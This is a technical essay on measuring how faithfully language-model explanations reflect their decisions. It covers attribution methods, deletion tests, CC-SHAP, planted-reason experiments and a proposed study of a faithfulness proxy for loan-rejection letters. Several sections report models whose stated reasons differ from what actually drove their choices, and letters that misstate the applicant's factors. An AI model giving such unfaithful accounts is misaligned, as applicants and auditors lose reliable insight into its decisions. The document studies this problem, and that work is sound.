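Sundararajan and colleagues justify the straight path partly by symmetry, since it is the only single path that always gives equal scores to two features with identical roles and values. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) cautions that the method still depends on assumptions, because results of this kind fix the type of attribution in advance. SHAP, which averages over different orders of adding the features, can give different scores from integrated gradients. For the function min($x_1$, $x_2$) at (1, 3), with baseline (0, 0), integrated gradients gives the whole score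 of 1 to $x_1$, while SHAP gives each feature 0.5. Sundararajan and colleagues concede that a preference for either result seems somewhat subjective.

### Choosing a baseline for text

The baseline can change the scores completely. For $F = x_1 x_2$ at (1, 2), moving the baseline from (0, 0) to (1, 0) changes the scores from 1 and 1 to 0 and 2. The score for $x_1$ must be zero with the second baseline because $x_1$ has the same value there as in the input. Both sets of scores are correct and add up to 2, but they explain the change in $F$ from different starting points.

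A black picture is a fairly natural baseline for images, but text has no obvious equivalent. Sundararajan and colleagues set every token's input vector to zero because training tends to give unimportant words short vectors, though they acknowledge that this is not a valid input for a text model. Others use a real token. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025), for example, uses the end-of-sequence marker. With either baseline, the path passes through points that correspond to no actual text, such as the point halfway between "48" and an end marker. A model might respond to these vectors in ways that reveal little about how it handles real applications.

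Integrated gradients scores depend on the choice of baseline, as an audit of names shows. Suppose an auditor wants to know whether the name "Darnell" affected a rejection, and uses the same application with "Todd" as the baseline. If each name is a single token, the two texts differ only in that token, so all other tokens score zero. By completeness, the name's score is the entire difference between the two rejection probabilities. If the service reports probabilities, the auditor could have got the same number without access to the model's internals, by submitting both applications and subtracting.

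With a baseline of zeros, the name's score would instead compare "Darnell" with no name, averaged over versions of the application in which the embeddings of all the other words are also scaled toward zero, so it is hard to say what score would count as discrimination.

### Time and memory

Backpropagation needs the intermediate results from every layer, so computing gradients takes more memory than generating text. *ICE* (Basu and Chakraborty, 2026) evaluated explanations of seven language models but left out integrated gradients for those with 7 billion parameters or more, citing memory constraints. The three open-weight models in Veldanda's study are far larger. At two bytes per parameter, Qwen3 32B takes up about 64 gigabytes and Llama 3.3 70B about 140, not counting intermediate results.

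Integrated gradients can, however, be run on models with more than seven billion parameters. Walker and Ewetz ran it with 20 steps on two models with 8 billion parameters, although in one test they used 250 examples per model for it and 500 for other methods. An auditor with enough hardware could run it on larger models.

Time may be a bigger obstacle for whole explanations. Attributing one decision token in 20 steps takes 20 forward and backward passes. Attributing a 100-token explanation takes 2,000, because the model computes a separate probability for each token it writes. EFP uses 320 texts per model, so attributing all of them would take about 640,000 passes. Veldanda also queried the open-weight models through an online service, so he would have had to run them himself to get gradients or attention weights.

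### The impossibility results

The scores may not show what would have changed a decision, even with unlimited hardware and a sensible baseline. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2024) proves this for all attribution methods that are complete and linear, including integrated gradients and SHAP. A method is linear if, when one model's output is a weighted sum of two other models' outputs, the method's scores for that model are the same weighted sum of its scores for the other two.

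A case with a single feature shows the basic problem. Suppose two lenders' models use only the length of the loan, and the auditor uses 12 months as the baseline. Both models give a 12-month loan an approval score of 0.9 and a 48-month loan 0.2, and both lenders approve any loan that scores at least 0.5.

| | 12 months | 24 months | 48 months | Attribution to length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Score falls steadily** | 0.9 | 0.67 | 0.2 | −0.7 |
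| **Score falls sharply before 18 months, then stays level** | 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.2 | −0.7 |

With only one feature, the attribution must equal 0.2 − 0.9 = −0.7 for both models because of completeness. But a rejected applicant who asks for 24 months instead would get the loan from the first lender and not from the second, and she can't tell from the attribution which lender she has.

Bilodeau and colleagues extended this to models with many features. They treated the attribution as a test for some behaviour of the model, such as whether a small change to a feature would raise the output. Sensitivity is the test's rate of correct detections, and specificity is its rate of correctly reporting that the behaviour is absent. In the worst case,

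$$\text{sensitivity} \le 1 - \text{specificity}$$

The right-hand side is the false-alarm rate, so a test that detects 70% of the models with the behaviour may also raise a false alarm for 70% of those without it, which is no better than flagging 70% of models at random. The result requires the class of possible models to be varied enough, and neural networks easily meet this condition.

Defenders of attribution can fairly reply that this is a worst case, and that the models lenders train may be much better behaved. An auditor who knew that approval scores fell steadily with length could learn a lot from −0.7, but it is difficult to know this in advance. The theorem doesn't cover attention rollout, whose scores add up to 1 whatever the output, but this is hardly an advantage.

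Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then querying the model directly. In the loan example, that means submitting an application with a 24-month term, which a black-box auditor can also do.

### Newer attribution methods

Several newer methods try to repair the faults of attention rollout and integrated gradients. HETA, the method that Pramanik and colleagues propose, combines three quantities for each token:

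- A version of rollout that follows only the paths ending at the token to be explained and takes the size of the value vectors into account.
- The curvature of the output, which can reveal an effect where the gradient is zero.
- The change in the model's predictions when the experimenter masks the token.

The method multiplies the first quantity by a weighted sum of the other two. Masking the length might solve the problem of the 48-month loan. Curvature alone would not, because a completely flat stretch has neither slope nor curvature.

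Pramanik and colleagues built 2,000 test items, each with a story passage, a science passage and a question about the science. A good method should give high scores to words in the science passage. Their measure is the total score of the important words in the science passage minus the total score in the story, so a negative result means the method gave the irrelevant text a higher score.

| | GPT-J | LLaMA | Phi-3 | Qwen2.5 |
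|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attention rollout** | −0.44 | −0.39 | −0.52 | −0.41 |
| **Integrated gradients** | −0.34 | −0.28 | −0.41 | −0.31 |
| **ReAgent** | 3.60 | 3.78 | 3.35 | 3.50 |
| **HETA** | 4.80 | 5.10 | 4.25 | 4.65 |

ReAgent replaces tokens with plausible alternatives and measures the change in the output. Rollout ranked last of the ten methods on all four models. Its bias towards early tokens may be part of the reason, since the story always came first.

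These figures need some caution. Pramanik and colleagues say they scaled each method's scores to add up to 1. HETA's scores are never negative, so its result could not exceed 1, yet the published values are all above 4. The ranking may still be right, but the size of the gaps is hard to interpret. Another reason for caution is that two language models, GPT-4o and GPT-5, chose which words counted as important.

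Layer-wise relevance propagation instead distributes the model's output backwards through the layers while keeping the total constant. *Attribution-based diagnostics for single-cell foundation models* (2026) compared it with integrated gradients and attention rollout on models of gene activity, some of them built on language models. It scored highest in all three sets of results, where larger values are better, and integrated gradients came close only in the first. Layer-wise relevance propagation scored 1.283, 0.945 and 5.140, integrated gradients scored 1.160, 0.068 and −1.576, and attention rollout scored 0.017, −0.002 and 0.885.

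Walker and Ewetz address a problem that matters particularly for written explanations. Most methods add up the direct influence of the prompt on each word the model writes, ignoring the influence of words it has already written. Suppose a model writes "rejected" and then gives a reason. The loan's length contributes 0.8 to "rejected" and the missed payment 0.2. The reason draws 0.7 on the word "rejected", 0.1 directly on the length and 0.2 directly on the missed payment. Counting only the direct influences, the payment matters twice as much as the length. Including the influence through "rejected" reverses the order:

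$$\text{length: } 0.1 + 0.7 \times 0.8 = 0.66 \qquad \text{payment: } 0.2 + 0.7 \times 0.2 = 0.34$$

Their framework, CAGE, does this for every generated token and works with any underlying attribution method. On mathematics problems, it improved the scores in all 40 deletion tests (explained below), by an average of 16%, and in 17 of 20 comparisons using another measure.

### Deletion tests

Most of these comparisons use a form of deletion test. The experimenter removes the highest-scoring parts of the prompt and measures how quickly the probability of the original answer falls. If the scores are faithful, the probability should fall early. Walker and Ewetz removed one sentence at a time and calculated the area under the resulting curve, so lower values are better. They also measured coverage, the share of the relevant sentences in a mathematics problem that received roughly their fair share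 of the score, where higher values are better. The table shows the results without CAGE.

| | Deletion, Llama 3 8B | Deletion, Qwen 3 8B | Coverage, Llama 3 8B | Coverage, Qwen 3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Integrated gradients** | 0.474 | 0.395 | 0.160 | 0.582 |
| **Replacing sentences** | 0.341 | 0.305 | 0.262 | 0.230 |
| **Context length probing** | 0.332 | 0.249 | 0.441 | 0.423 |
| **ReAgent** | 0.358 | 0.307 | 0.309 | 0.250 |

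The deletion tests used MorehopQA, a set of questions that require several steps of reasoning, and integrated gradients did worst on both models. But the tests may favour the other methods, because two of them get their scores by replacing sentences with end markers, which is also how Walker and Ewetz delete them. Measuring coverage involves no deletion, and integrated gradients had the best coverage on three of the four models they tested, though it did poorly on Llama 3 8B.

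The three competing methods in the table also don't need gradients or attention weights. They change the prompt and measure how the output probabilities change, so an auditor could run them through any service that reports those probabilities.

Some tests also include random scores as a control, and these can be hard to beat. Huang and Chan (2026), in *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, examined a test that keeps each word with a probability equal to its score. They found that the test unfairly favored methods with higher average scores because it kept more words for them. On film reviews, it kept about 80 words with random scores and 18 with integrated gradients.

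To correct for this, they raise all of a method's scores to a power that gives the desired average. Scores of 0.64 and 0.16, for instance, average 0.40, while their square roots, 0.8 and 0.4, average 0.60. The first version of the paper, from January 2026, gives these averages over five datasets, where higher is better:

| | Llama, keeping important words | Llama, removing them | Mistral, keeping important words | Mistral, removing them |
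|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Attention in the last layer** | 0.278 | 0.430 | 0.307 | 0.354 |
| **Integrated gradients** | 0.331 | 0.872 | 0.310 | 0.373 |
| **Random scores** | 0.379 | 1.078 | 0.333 | 0.548 |
| **Grad-ELLM** | 0.401 | 1.115 | 0.383 | 0.491 |

Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines attention with gradients. Integrated gradients scored below random in every column, although it beat random on some individual datasets. Either the method is poor or the test favors scores spread widely across the text, as random ones are. The revised version of the paper no longer reports a clear winner when the test keeps the important words, so the ranking seems unsettled.

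Sundararajan and colleagues anticipated this difficulty in 2017. They turned to mathematical properties because they could not find an experiment that distinguished a bad attribution method from a badly behaved model or from the side effects of altering the input. Deleting words makes a text unlike the model's usual input, and that alone might change the model's answer. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that many tests therefore replace each deleted token with a neutral one.

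Basu and Chakraborty measured how much such choices matter. In one of their examples, a model gave the phrase "a gorgeous, witty, seductive movie" a 0.78 probability of being positive. Attention picked out "gorgeous" and "seductive". With only those two words, the probability was 0.72, and with no words it was 0.50, so the two words preserved (0.72 − 0.50)/(0.78 − 0.50), or about 79%, of the effect. They did better than 46 of 50 random selections of words, a win rate of 92%. But when Basu and Chakraborty replaced the other words with text from other reviews instead of deleting them, the win rate fell to 44%.

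The same thing happened on a larger scale with e-SNLI, a dataset about logical relations between sentences. For a Llama 3.2 model, attention had a win rate of 86.4% with deletion and 42.6% with replacement, while plain gradients scored about 83% with both. On long film reviews, attention instead did better with replacement, at 91.8% compared with 71.3% for deletion. Across all models and English datasets, 18 of 56 win rates under deletion were below 50%, mostly for gradients. Basu and Chakraborty did not test rollout, and they used integrated gradients only on smaller models of a different type.

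They recommend reporting both deletion and replacement results and treating the gap between them as a measure of uncertainty. On e-SNLI, the Llama model's attention scores appeared faithful under deletion but worse than chance under replacement, so an auditor who used only one test would have accepted or rejected them depending on which test it was.

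## How a faithfulness proxy could be validated

Veldanda's proposal to correlate EFP with attention rollout and integrated gradients would need new data. His prompts state the outcome, so the models made no decisions to trace back to the input. A new study would have to let the model decide, and include some deliberately generic explanations to test whether EFP scores them differently from grounded ones.

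### A correlation study for EFP

The following design is a sketch, not a published protocol. For each application, the auditor would do four things:

1. Give an open-weight model, such as Qwen3 32B, the application without an outcome and ask it to approve or reject.
2. Ask the model to explain its decision and, in a separate conversation, to justify the opposite one. The distance between the two texts is the EFP level.
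3. Compute attribution scores for the decision and for the explanation, and measure how closely the two sets agree.
4. Resubmit the application with one fact changed at a time, to find out which facts change the decision.

After a few hundred applications, the auditor would correlate the EFP levels with the agreement scores. Levels suit this better than disparities, because the disparity between two explanations is zero when both are equally useless.

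The ordinary explanations form one arm of the study. In the generic arm, the model must explain the same decisions without mentioning anything specific to the applicant. In a third arm, it must attribute each decision to a fact that made no difference in step 4, such as the missed payment. Step 4 also shows which ordinary explanations are grounded, since changing the fact a grounded explanation cites should reverse the decision.

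| Explanation | Agreement of attributions | EFP level if EFP tracks faithfulness | EFP level if EFP tracks only wording |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Grounded** | High | High | High or low |
| **Generic** | Low to moderate | Low | Usually low |
| **False reason** | Low | Low | Often high |

The arm with false reasons is the hardest test for EFP, because specific reasons can produce a high level even when they are false. A high level in this arm would count against EFP.

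Without this arm, the study could easily produce a high but misleading correlation. Suppose three specific explanations have EFP levels of 0.30, 0.40 and 0.50 and agreement scores of 0.8, 0.6 and 0.8. Three generic ones have levels of 0.02, 0.04 and 0.06 and agreement scores of 0.2, 0 and 0.2. The correlation is zero within each group but 0.91 across all six. EFP would usefully separate specific from generic text, but it would not help an auditor decide which of two specific explanations is more faithful. The auditor should therefore also report the correlation within each arm.

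A weak correlation would settle little, because it could mean that either EFP or the attributions are poor, and both attribution methods Veldanda names have done badly in recent comparisons. Step 4 can partly check the attributions. If changing the 48-month length reverses the decision and changing anything else does not, an attribution method that gives the length a low score is unreliable for that application.

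A strong correlation could also come from length. A one-word change moves the embedding of a long text less than that of a short one, and attributions for a long explanation average over more words, so both quantities may vary with length. Comparing explanations of similar length would reduce this problem. Detecting a correlation of 0.3 with 80% probability also requires about 85 applications in each arm, more than the 20 templates per domain in Veldanda.

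### Comparing the sources of an answer and its explanation

A measure for step 3 already exists. Parcalabescu and Frank (2023), in *On Measuring Faithfulness or Self-consistency of Natural Language Explanations*, introduced CC-SHAP, which compares how much each part of the prompt contributes to a model's answer and to its explanation. They mask random parts of the prompt and use the changes in the output probabilities to estimate a SHAP value φ for each input token. They then convert the values into ratios, so that the answer and the explanation are on the same scale:

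$$r_j = \frac{\phi_j}{\sum_i |\phi_i|}$$

CC-SHAP computes the ratios for each token in the explanation and averages them. The score is the cosine similarity between these averages and the ratios for the answer. EFP also uses cosine similarity, but both of its vectors represent the meanings of texts, whereas one of the vectors in CC-SHAP comes from the decision.

The table applies CC-SHAP to the woman whose loan the model refused because of the 48 months. The ratios are invented.

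| | 48 months | Missed payment | Two years in job | CC-SHAP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **The decision to reject** | 0.8 | 0.1 | −0.1 | |
| **"48 months is too long."** | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| **"48 months is too short."** | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.95 |
| **"You missed a payment."** | 0.1 | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.23 |
| **"We weighed your whole situation."** | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.57 |

CC-SHAP gives the false reason a low score, which EFP does not reliably do. The generic letter scores higher than the false one, because a model that draws a little on every part of its input also draws a little on the parts that mattered.

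The letter that calls a loan "too short" shows why agreement is not enough. It uses the right fact but makes a false claim about it, so an applicant who believed it would ask for an even longer loan. Parcalabescu and Frank base CC-SHAP on an idea similar to one in a 2021 study by Sarah Wiegreffe and colleagues, who described such agreement as necessary but not sufficient for faithfulness. A high CC-SHAP score may not be strictly necessary either. The score averages over every token of the explanation, so a polite opening that repeats the applicant's name lowers the agreement even if the reason that follows is correct.

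Parcalabescu and Frank tested 11 models, all now old, on 100 examples from each of five tasks. On e-SNLI, the base versions of two LLaMA 2 models and Mistral 7B scored between −0.11 and −0.08 for explanations written after the answer, while the chat versions scored between 0.13 and 0.18. Chat training seems to have helped these models, but the chat versions' explanations still drew on quite different parts of the prompt from their answers. The Falcon models did not follow this pattern, and model size made no clear difference.

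The measure takes about four minutes per example. A three-arm study using Veldanda's 160 descriptions of people would need 480 explanations, which would take about 32 hours for each model, and probably more if the explanations are long.

CC-SHAP also needs only the output probabilities, not gradients or attention weights. Its creators present it as a step closer to the model's internals, but an auditor could compute it through any service that reports probabilities, so correlating EFP with CC-SHAP would compare two black-box measures. The comparison would still be informative, because only CC-SHAP takes the decision into account.

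Cosine similarity may also not be the best choice. *Aligning What LLMs Do and Say* (2026) compares attributions for decisions and explanations across a large set of models and datasets. It finds that Spearman's rank correlation, which uses only the order of the scores, is a more reliable signal of alignment than cosine similarity. It also reports that using attributions to train models to prefer better-aligned explanations improved alignment without reducing task accuracy. An auditor testing such a model would need a different measure of faithfulness, because its developers would have trained it to do well on this one.

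### Self-consistency or faithfulness?

Parcalabescu and Frank argue that CC-SHAP, like the other tests they examined, measures self-consistency rather than faithfulness. Most of these tests change the input and check whether the model's outputs remain consistent. A model could pass even if it produced its answers and explanations by separate internal processes that happened to match. It could also contradict itself while using the same parameters for both. They conclude that nobody can judge faithfulness without looking inside the model, and that even then it is unclear how similar the two processes would have to be for an explanation to count as faithful.

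A comparison of faithfulness tests shows that they can't all be measuring the same thing. On e-SNLI, the share of LLaMA 2 7B's explanations that passed ranged from 1% to 65%, depending on the test. GPT-2, a small, early model, always passed two tests and always failed three others. It hardly reacts to changes in its prompt, so it passes tests that require its answer to stay the same and fails tests that require it to change.

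Their argument is strongest if faithfulness means describing the model's internal process. But if an explanation only has to report what the decision depended on, changing the input and observing the decision gives direct evidence. The lender's model approves the loan at 24 months and rejects it at 48, which shows that the length mattered without anyone inspecting the model's parameters. EFP doesn't test faithfulness in either sense, because it never compares an explanation with a decision the model made.

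Attributions can also guide an explanation as the model writes it. In *Faithful Serum*, Alon, Zimerman and Wolf (2026) use an attribution method to score how much each token mattered to a decision. They then use those scores to intervene in the model's attention while it writes the explanation, which requires no training. In tests with counterfactuals (altered versions of the input), ordinary explanations were often unfaithful, and the intervention significantly improved their faithfulness across several models, benchmarks and prompts.

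This would give an auditor two explanations of the same decision, one of them probably more faithful than the other. If EFP tracks faithfulness, it should rise with the intervention. The auditor would have to confirm that faithfulness improved by using altered inputs, as Alon and colleagues did. Using the attributions again would be circular, since they shaped the text.

### Criteria that rank explanations in opposite orders

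An auditor who has access to the model still has to choose a criterion, and the choice can determine which explanation wins. Shanklin, Němeček and Biega (2026), in *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness*, prove this for three common criteria:

- Infidelity is the error in predicting, from the attribution scores, how the output will change when the input changes.
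- Sufficiency is the loss in the output when only the features named in the explanation remain.
- Comprehensiveness is the loss in the output when those features are removed.

Their example is a model with four features and an output of 20 when all four are present. Removing one feature at a time lowers the output by 12, 3, 2 and 1. Three explanations score the features differently, and each gives its two highest-scoring features as the reasons.

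| Features named | Infidelity (lower is better) | Sufficiency (lower is better) | Comprehensiveness (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1 and 2** | **0** | 19 | 14 |
| **2 and 3** | 25.5 | **13** | 15 |
| **3 and 4** | 28 | 14 | **19** |

Each explanation is best by one criterion. The scores behind the top row perfectly predict the effect of removing each single feature. But features 1 and 2 alone produce an output of only 1, so they are far from sufficient.

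Shanklin and colleagues show that eight existing criteria differ in which inputs they compare, what change they count as favourable and how they combine the results. They argue that none of the criteria is wrong, because an explanation for a loan rejection such as "because of the 48 months" is ambiguous. It could mean that a shorter loan would have been approved, or that the length alone was enough for a rejection. The purpose of the explanation has to guide the choice of criterion.

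They apply this to a method that researchers at Wells Fargo proposed for choosing the reasons in rejection letters. The method uses a form of SHAP to divide the difference in score between the applicant and an approved reference applicant among the factors, and the letter names the factors that contribute most. Suppose a short credit history and heavy use of existing credit together add 4 points to an applicant's risk score, but neither adds anything alone. A past late payment adds 3 points, and recent credit inquiries add 2.5. The method assigns 2 points to each of the first two factors, so a letter with two reasons names the late payment and the inquiries.

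But correcting either of the unnamed factors would remove 4 points, more than correcting either of the named ones. If the credit bureau had recorded the applicant's credit use incorrectly, the letter would give her no reason to check it. A validation study that treated these scores as the truth would score an explanation lower for mentioning her credit use, even though that might be the most helpful thing to tell her.

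The EFP study should therefore specify in advance how it interprets an explanation's claim. For rejected applicants, the most useful claim is probably that changing the cited fact would have changed the decision. The auditor could also repeat the analysis with a second criterion. If EFP correlated positively with one criterion and negatively with the other, neither correlation would validate it in general.

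### Models with a planted reason

Researchers can edit a model so that they know its reasons and don't have to estimate them. In *A Causal Lens for Evaluating Faithfulness Metrics*, Zaman and Srivastava (2025) edit two copies of a model to give the same answer for different reasons. One copy treats the singer Rihanna as a researcher, and the other treats her as a lawyer. Both should answer no when asked whether she is a singer. "Rihanna is a researcher" is a faithful explanation for the first copy's answer but not for the second's.

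A good metric should score the faithful explanation higher. Zaman and Srivastava call the share of cases in which it does so Causal Diagnosticity:

$$D(F) = \frac{1}{|Z|} \sum_{i} \mathbb{1}\left[F_{\bar{M}}(\bar{\varepsilon}_i) > F_{\bar{M}}(\tilde{\varepsilon}_i)\right]$$

Here *F* is the metric, *Z* is the set of explanation pairs and $\bar{M}$ is the edited copy under test. The explanation $\bar{\varepsilon}_i$ is faithful to that copy, and $\tilde{\varepsilon}_i$ belongs to the other copy. The indicator 𝟙 is 1 if the inequality holds and 0 otherwise. If a metric ranks 70 of 100 pairs correctly, its diagnosticity is 0.7.

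They built four tasks this way: checking facts, completing analogies about capitals and cities, counting objects, and answering questions that require several facts. One counting question asks how many of "countertop", "grape" and "kiwifruit" are fruits. The normal answer is two. A copy that treats the countertop as a fruit and the grape as furniture also answers two, but it counts the countertop and the kiwifruit.

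The main experiments used Qwen2.5 7B and Gemma 2 9B. Zaman and Srivastava made the edits by putting the new facts in the prompt, and they generated the explanations from the edits so that each one mentioned the planted reason. They tested seven metrics:

- **CC-SHAP**, both for explanations written after the answer and for step-by-step reasoning before it.
- **Simulatability**, which measures whether an explanation helps another model predict the answer.
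- **Counterfactual Edits**, which inserts a random word into the question. An explanation fails if the answer changes and the explanation doesn't mention the word.
- **Early Answering, Filler Tokens and Adding Mistakes**, which damage the model's reasoning by cutting it short, replacing it with dots or inserting errors. If the answer depends on the reasoning, it should change.
- **Paraphrasing**, which rewords the reasoning. The answer should stay the same.

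The table gives the diagnosticity for Qwen first and Gemma second. Zaman and Srivastava compare every score with 0.5, the level they expect from chance.

| | Fact checking | Analogies | Counting | Several facts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **CC-SHAP, after the answer** | 0.554 / 0.540 | 0.345 / 0.898 | 0.551 / 0.466 | 0.475 / 0.560 |
| **Simulatability** | 0.013 / 0.077 | 0.008 / 0.007 | 0.011 / 0.011 | 0.005 / 0.020 |
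| **Counterfactual Edits** | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 | 0.000 / 0.000 |
| **Early Answering** | 0.752 / 0.416 | 0.501 / 0.300 | 0.468 / 0.286 | 0.490 / 0.465 |
| **Filler Tokens** | 0.824 / 0.280 | 0.554 / 0.551 | 0.432 / 0.266 | 0.515 / 0.470 |
| **Adding Mistakes** | 0.493 / 0.405 | 0.580 / 0.599 | 0.579 / 0.417 | 0.440 / 0.550 |
| **Paraphrasing** | 0.561 / 0.563 | 0.561 / 0.509 | 0.609 / 0.581 | 0.510 / 0.535 |
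| **CC-SHAP, before the answer** | 0.559 / 0.598 | 0.318 / 0.939 | 0.539 / 0.506 | 0.490 / 0.540 |

No metric did significantly better than chance on every task, and none did on the questions that require several facts. Paraphrasing was the most reliable, scoring significantly above 0.5 in five of the eight columns of results, but never above 0.61. Filler Tokens had the best result on fact checking with Qwen and one of the worst with Gemma, so an auditor who relied on results from one model would have badly misjudged it on the other.

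The scores near zero are weaker evidence against the metrics than they appear, because the formula counts a tie as a failure and pass-or-fail metrics produce many ties. A pass-or-fail metric with results set by coin flips would score the faithful explanation strictly higher only 25% of the time, so 0.5 is the wrong benchmark for it. Counterfactual Edits probably tied every time, because the explanations were prepared before the random word was inserted and so would not be expected to mention it. When Zaman and Srivastava used a pass-or-fail version of Filler Tokens on fact checking, Qwen's score fell from 0.824 to 0.008.

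The planted reasons also need checking. A model should assign a higher probability to an explanation that matches its edit than to one that doesn't, so Zaman and Srivastava compared the two probabilities. The matching explanation had the higher probability in nearly all fact-checking cases but in less than half of the analogy cases. The extreme CC-SHAP results on analogies, such as 0.345 and 0.898, are therefore hard to trust.

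The metrics scored lower on average when the model's parameters were edited instead of its prompt, and when the model wrote its own explanations, which often failed to mention the planted fact. Four of the metrics were tested on Qwen models with up to 72 billion parameters and did not improve consistently with model size.

### EFP with a planted reason

The same approach would work for loans. An experimenter could instruct one copy of a model to reject every loan over 36 months and another to reject everyone who has missed a payment. Both would reject the woman who missed a payment and asked for 48 months. The letter about the 48 months would be faithful only to the first copy, and the letter about the missed payment only to the second.

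Suppose the experimenter scores both letters with EFP, using contrastive explanations prepared in advance. The formula has no term for the model, so each letter gets the same score for both copies. If the letter about the 48 months scores higher, EFP ranks the letters correctly for the first copy and incorrectly for the second. Its diagnosticity over both copies is therefore 0.5, or lower if there are ties. The same is true of any measure that uses only the texts, whatever the encoder.

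Letting each copy write its own contrastive explanation would be closer to how EFP normally works, but it might make the result worse. To justify an approval, the copy with the 36-month rule would probably write that 48 months is acceptable. That text is close to the faithful letter, which says 48 months is too long, and far from the unfaithful letter about the missed payment, so the unfaithful letter would get the higher EFP level.

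The experimenter could add a third letter that cites only "our lending criteria". This would show directly whether a measure ranks a grounded explanation above a generic one.

### Reasons inferred from choices

Planted reasons may be simpler than the ones models normally use. In *Superficial Beliefs in LLM Decision-Making*, Freedman and Toni (2026) instead inferred a model's priorities from its choices. In each problem, a model chose between two options, such as two drugs, each rated low, medium or high on four attributes. It then named the attribute that had mattered most.

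For each model and topic, they fitted a logistic regression to 4,800 choices on training problems:

$$\log \frac{p}{1-p} = \beta_0 + \sum_f \beta_f d_f$$

Here *p* is the probability of choosing option A, $d_f$ is A's advantage on attribute *f*, and $\beta_f$ is that attribute's weight. Suppose drug A is one level more effective, drug B is two levels safer, and they are otherwise equal. If efficacy has a weight of 1.5, safety has a weight of 1, and $\beta_0$ is zero, efficacy contributes 1.5 in favour of A and safety 2 in favour of B. The regression therefore predicts B and attributes the choice to safety.

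On new problems, the regressions predicted 80.4% of the models' choices. The attribute a model named matched the inferred driver only 61.0% of the time. Agreement ranged from 36.8% for GPT-5-nano without extended reasoning on software choices to 85.2% for GPT-5-mini with reasoning on policy choices. The models hardly ever named an irrelevant attribute, such as the symmetry of a drug's packaging, so they were not answering at random.

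The named attribute differed from the driver 42.0% of the time when the two largest contributions were nearly equal, compared with 11.0% when one clearly dominated.

A regression only approximates the language model's behavior, so when the driver it infers differs from the model's stated reason, the stated reason could still be right. Freedman and Toni tested this in 314 cases where the two disagreed. Removing the inferred driver from the description changed the choice 59.2% of the time, while removing the stated attribute changed it 36.0% of the time. The inferred driver was the better indicator of what the choice depended on, though far from perfect.

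This approach needs only the model's choices, so it suits an auditor with no access to the model's internals. To test EFP, the auditor could ask the model for a full explanation of each choice and of its opposite, then compare the EFP levels of explanations that cite the inferred driver with those that don't. A full explanation could also be generic, which was impossible in the original study because the model had to name an attribute. The approach is harder to use on real applications, where the facts are given in prose rather than as ratings.

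### Letters checked against known scores

When a statistical model makes the decision and a language model only writes the letter, the auditor already has scores to compare the letter with. Van den Bulck and colleagues measured three kinds of accuracy: whether a letter states the applicant's details correctly, whether it gives the right direction for each feature's effect, and whether it puts the main features in the right order. For each kind, the score is

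$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{\text{number of correct statements}}{\text{number of statements that can be checked}}$$

A separate language model extracted the statements without seeing the correct answers. Van den Bulck and colleagues checked 100 of these extractions by hand and found 94 fully correct. They also checked the extractions behind every significant difference between groups.

| | Details | Direction | Order |
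|---|---|---|---|
| **Claude Sonnet 4.6** | 98.9% | 98.6% | 92.4% |
| **GPT-4.1** | 99.8% | 94.4% | 90.6% |
| **Mistral Large** | 95.0% | 89.7% | 80.5% |
| **GPT-4o mini** | 95.5% | 71.2% | 72.5% |
| **Ministral 14B** | 92.9% | 76.2% | 72.8% |

The smaller models usually copied the details correctly but often misrepresented their effect. In 86% of the cases where the direction of the effect was wrong, the letter presented something in the applicant's favour as a reason for the adverse decision.

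The accuracy scores directly measure unequal faithfulness between groups, and Van den Bulck and colleagues found 19 significant differences. An auditor could add EFP to this study by requesting a letter for the opposite outcome in each case. If EFP works as intended, pairs of people with a large EFP disparity should also have a large gap in accuracy.

GPT-4o mini misrepresented short work experience for almost everyone who had it, and more women than men had it. The letters to both groups might still change equally with the outcome, so the EFP disparity could be close to zero despite a 33-point gap in accuracy.

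Hiding personal characteristics from the language model does not necessarily help. When Van den Bulck and colleagues removed details such as gender and age from the prompt, GPT-4o mini made more errors about some groups, and the accuracy of the details in women's letters fell from 95.6% to 84.2%. For instance, the model told employees who had outside job offers that they had few, and suggested this might show a lack of confidence in their current role. Van den Bulck and colleagues did not test an instruction to ignore these characteristics, such as Veldanda's "blind" prefix, so their result does not show how that would affect accuracy.

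Simple counts can also show that generic text appears more often for some groups than others. When Claude Sonnet 4.6 wrote letters about law school admission, 38% of those for non-white applicants included a statement that race and gender had played no role, compared with 12% of those for white applicants. Letters with the statement mentioned 10.7% of the applicant's secondary features, compared with 23.6% for letters without it. The statement was true, but because the letters had a word limit, it left less room for facts about the applicant.

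### What human readers could establish

Human raters could test whether an explanation is generic. They would read a rejection letter with the applicant's name removed and try to pick which of four similar rejected applications it was written for. Guessing would succeed 25% of the time, so if raters did no better, the letters would be generic for practical purposes. Raters should do much better with letters that mention a 48-month loan or a missed payment, provided the other applications differed on those points.

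This would help with Veldanda's mitigation experiment, because raters could match explanations from before and after he added the prefixes. If their accuracy fell to chance, the prefixes had made the explanations generic. If it stayed the same or rose, it is much less likely that the prefixes had this effect, but the explanations could still be false.

Raters could not determine whether the explanations were faithful. Parcalabescu and Frank point out that nobody can trace how billions of parameters interact to produce a decision. When an explanation seems implausible, either it is unfaithful or the model reasons in a way that people don't. Suppose a lender's model rejected applications because they arrived on a Tuesday. Raters would probably mark down a rejection letter that gave the real reason and prefer one that cited a missed payment.

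The auditor could also show raters the model's decisions on altered applications. The raters would see that the model rejected the woman when her record was clean and approved her at 24 months, so they could tell that the letter about the missed payment was false. But a program could make the same comparison, and the evidence would come from the model's decisions rather than from the raters' judgement of the letter.
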